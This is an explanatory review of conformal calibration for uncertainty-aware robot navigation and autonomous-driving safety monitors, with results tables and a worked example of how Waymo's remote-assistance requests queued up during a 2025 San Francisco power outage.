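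A robot that follows a route makes a different number of decisions each time, and each decision depends on the previous ones. Even if the steps were independent, 90% coverage at each of six steps would cover the whole route only 53% of the time. *ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) treats each complete route as one calibration case and uses its worst step as the score, so a threshold that covers the worst step also covers all the others.

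In tests of agents that follow written directions through computer models of real buildings, calibrating on whole routes produced larger sets of options than calibrating step by step. With a 90% target, step-by-step calibration of a navigation model called DUET covered 85.4% of steps in unfamiliar buildings, with an average of 2.6 options per set. Calibrating on whole routes covered 96.5% of steps, with an average of 6.7 options. Coverage of entire routes still fell below the target in five of six combinations of model and dataset, because the calibration routes came from buildings the models had seen in training.

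Feliren and colleagues then let DUET ask for help whenever its set exceeded a certain size.

| The agent asks when the set has | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 0 | 71.2% |
| More than 15 options | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 options | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 option | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The simulator acted as the helper in this test, and it knew the map and never made a mistake. A person who was right 95% of the time would answer four questions in a row correctly on only 81% of routes. The guarantee also no longer holds once the agent asks for help, because the agent then visits places it would not have reached by itself, and the calibration routes contained no such interventions.

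A robot searching for an object can sometimes fall back on options it passed over earlier. In *CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a robot receives the name of an object, such as "chair", and a multimodal model scores the directions it could take. If no direction passes the conformal threshold, the robot turns around, returns to an earlier position and tries the best unexplored option. This would be a poor fallback for a car on a one-way street. The threshold is guaranteed to keep a successful route that the researchers' offline search could find, with a probability of 70% in simulation and 55% on the real robot, but the robot may not choose that route. On the real robot, success was 24.9% higher than in the version without calibration, but the evaluation had only 24 episodes.

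A navigating robot can be confident at every step and still make no progress, for example by repeatedly turning left and right in front of the same door. *GroundControl* (Darabi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for such failures by tracking the robot's distance to its goal. Its score rises when the distance stops falling steadily or the robot keeps reversing its actions. Over 300 simulated episodes, the score ranked failures almost perfectly.

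This is weaker evidence of early warning than it seems. The score includes the robot's final distance from the goal, and the test defines success as ending within one metre of it, so the score partly measures the outcome it is meant to predict. A robot looking for a chair in an unfamiliar house also wouldn't know its distance to the chair, so it couldn't compute the score. The method is more plausible for a delivery robot with a known destination, but to give early warning it would have to work using only data from the first part of the journey.

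### A monitor for planned driving paths

In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) draw a car's planned path on the image from its front camera and ask a multimodal model whether the path is safe. A path counts as unsafe if following it for 2.5 seconds causes a collision. Without calibration, Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 4.6% of the unsafe paths and Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason2-8B flagged 39.1%.

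The monitor improves on this by using a linear probe to estimate the probability of a collision from the model's internal state. Conformal calibration then sets separate thresholds for "unsafe" and "safe", so that accuracy on the many safe examples cannot hide misses among the few unsafe ones. Each threshold also depends on the scene. If the camera shows a pedestrian near the kerb, calibration images that produce similar internal states count for more than images of an empty road. A separate set of labelled images is then used to correct these local thresholds. The monitor raises an alarm whenever "unsafe" is in the prediction set.

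The local weighting adapts the threshold to the scene, but the guarantee still applies only on average. If the assumptions hold, the monitor flags at least 90% of unsafe paths overall, but it may miss a larger share of paths towards a pedestrian than of paths towards a wall.

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged | Safe paths flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, uncalibrated | 4.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen, without local weighting | 77.5% | 27.7% |
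| Qwen, full method | 89.6% | 51.8% |
| Cosmos, uncalibrated | 39.1% | 1.9% |
| Cosmos, without local weighting | 80.5% | 30.4% |
| Cosmos, full method | 88.4% | 44.5% |

The full method came close to its target in scenarios it had not seen during calibration. But with Qwen, it raised false alarms on about 6,650 of the 12,832 safe images, so only a quarter of its alarms were correct. Collisions are far rarer on real roads. If one planned path in 10,000 led to a collision and the false alarm rate stayed the same, there would be nearly 5,800 false alarms for every correct one. The test used deliberately difficult situations, so the rate might be lower in ordinary driving, but a car could not brake hard at every alarm. Marques and colleagues suggest a different response when the set contains both labels, which happened on 37.6% of the images with Qwen. The car might slow down in those cases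 and stop only when "unsafe" is the sole label.

The data were 40,455 images from only 90 drives, all in the CARLA simulator, and neighbouring images from the same drive are nearly identical. The researchers acknowledge that this breaks exchangeability, so the 89.6% is an experimental result, not a guaranteed rate.

Closed-loop driving, where the monitor's alarms control the car, would break further assumptions. The test applied the monitor to recorded images, so its alarms never changed what happened next. If a real car brakes at an alarm, the driver behind may brake or swerve, and the next image shows a situation that is not in the recordings. The labels also assume that the car follows its path for the full 2.5 seconds, but a working planner would keep revising it. Adaptive conformal inference has a related problem because it updates its threshold after each outcome, and once a car brakes,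 there is no way to observe whether the original path would have caused a collision.

### When every car asks at once

Any policy that defers to a person depends on someone being free to answer. Waymo reported that its driverless taxis in San Francisco crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during a power failure on 20 December 2025. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The outage caused a backlog of these requests. Some cars stood waiting for answers and added to the congestion, and Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

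The outage illustrates a weakness in a fallback policy. A confirmation check can be sensible for each car and still fail when hundreds of cars need one at the same time. Waymo described the checks as a precaution from its early deployment. The figures don't show how often a car was wrong or whether a confidence score triggered the requests, so the outage is not a measured failure of a multimodal model's confidence.

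Suppose a fleet has 500 cars, each car sends six help requests an hour, and each request takes an operator one minute. The requests add up to 3,000 minutes of work per hour, enough to fully occupy 50 operators. Because requests arrive unevenly, the company would need more than 50 operators to avoid queues even on a normal day.

Now suppose an outage makes each car ask for help after every five minutes of driving, and only 50 operators are on duty. They can answer 50 requests a minute, so each of the 500 cars gets an answer once every ten minutes on average. In those ten minutes, the car drives for five, waits in the queue for four and talks to an operator for one. Half the fleet is standing still at any moment, some of it at junchtions where the signals have failed. A company that staffed for the average request rate, as if the cars ran into difficulty independently, would not expect this.

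The operator needs a rule for cars whose requests for help go unanswered. A car could send its request before it reaches the junction, while it still has somewhere safe to wait, and turn off or pull over if the reply is late. Lowering the confidence threshold during an outage would shorten the queue of requests, but the cars would then act on less certain predictions just when the roads are least familiar.

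When many cars need help for the same reason, one operator could answer for all of them by confirming that the power is out in a district and instructing every car there to treat dark signals as four-way stops, instead of 50 operators confirming it junction by junction. Waymo said after the outage that it would give its cars this kind of information about power failures. Sharing it this way would remove most of the queue in the example, but a mistaken instruction would reach the whole fleet at once.
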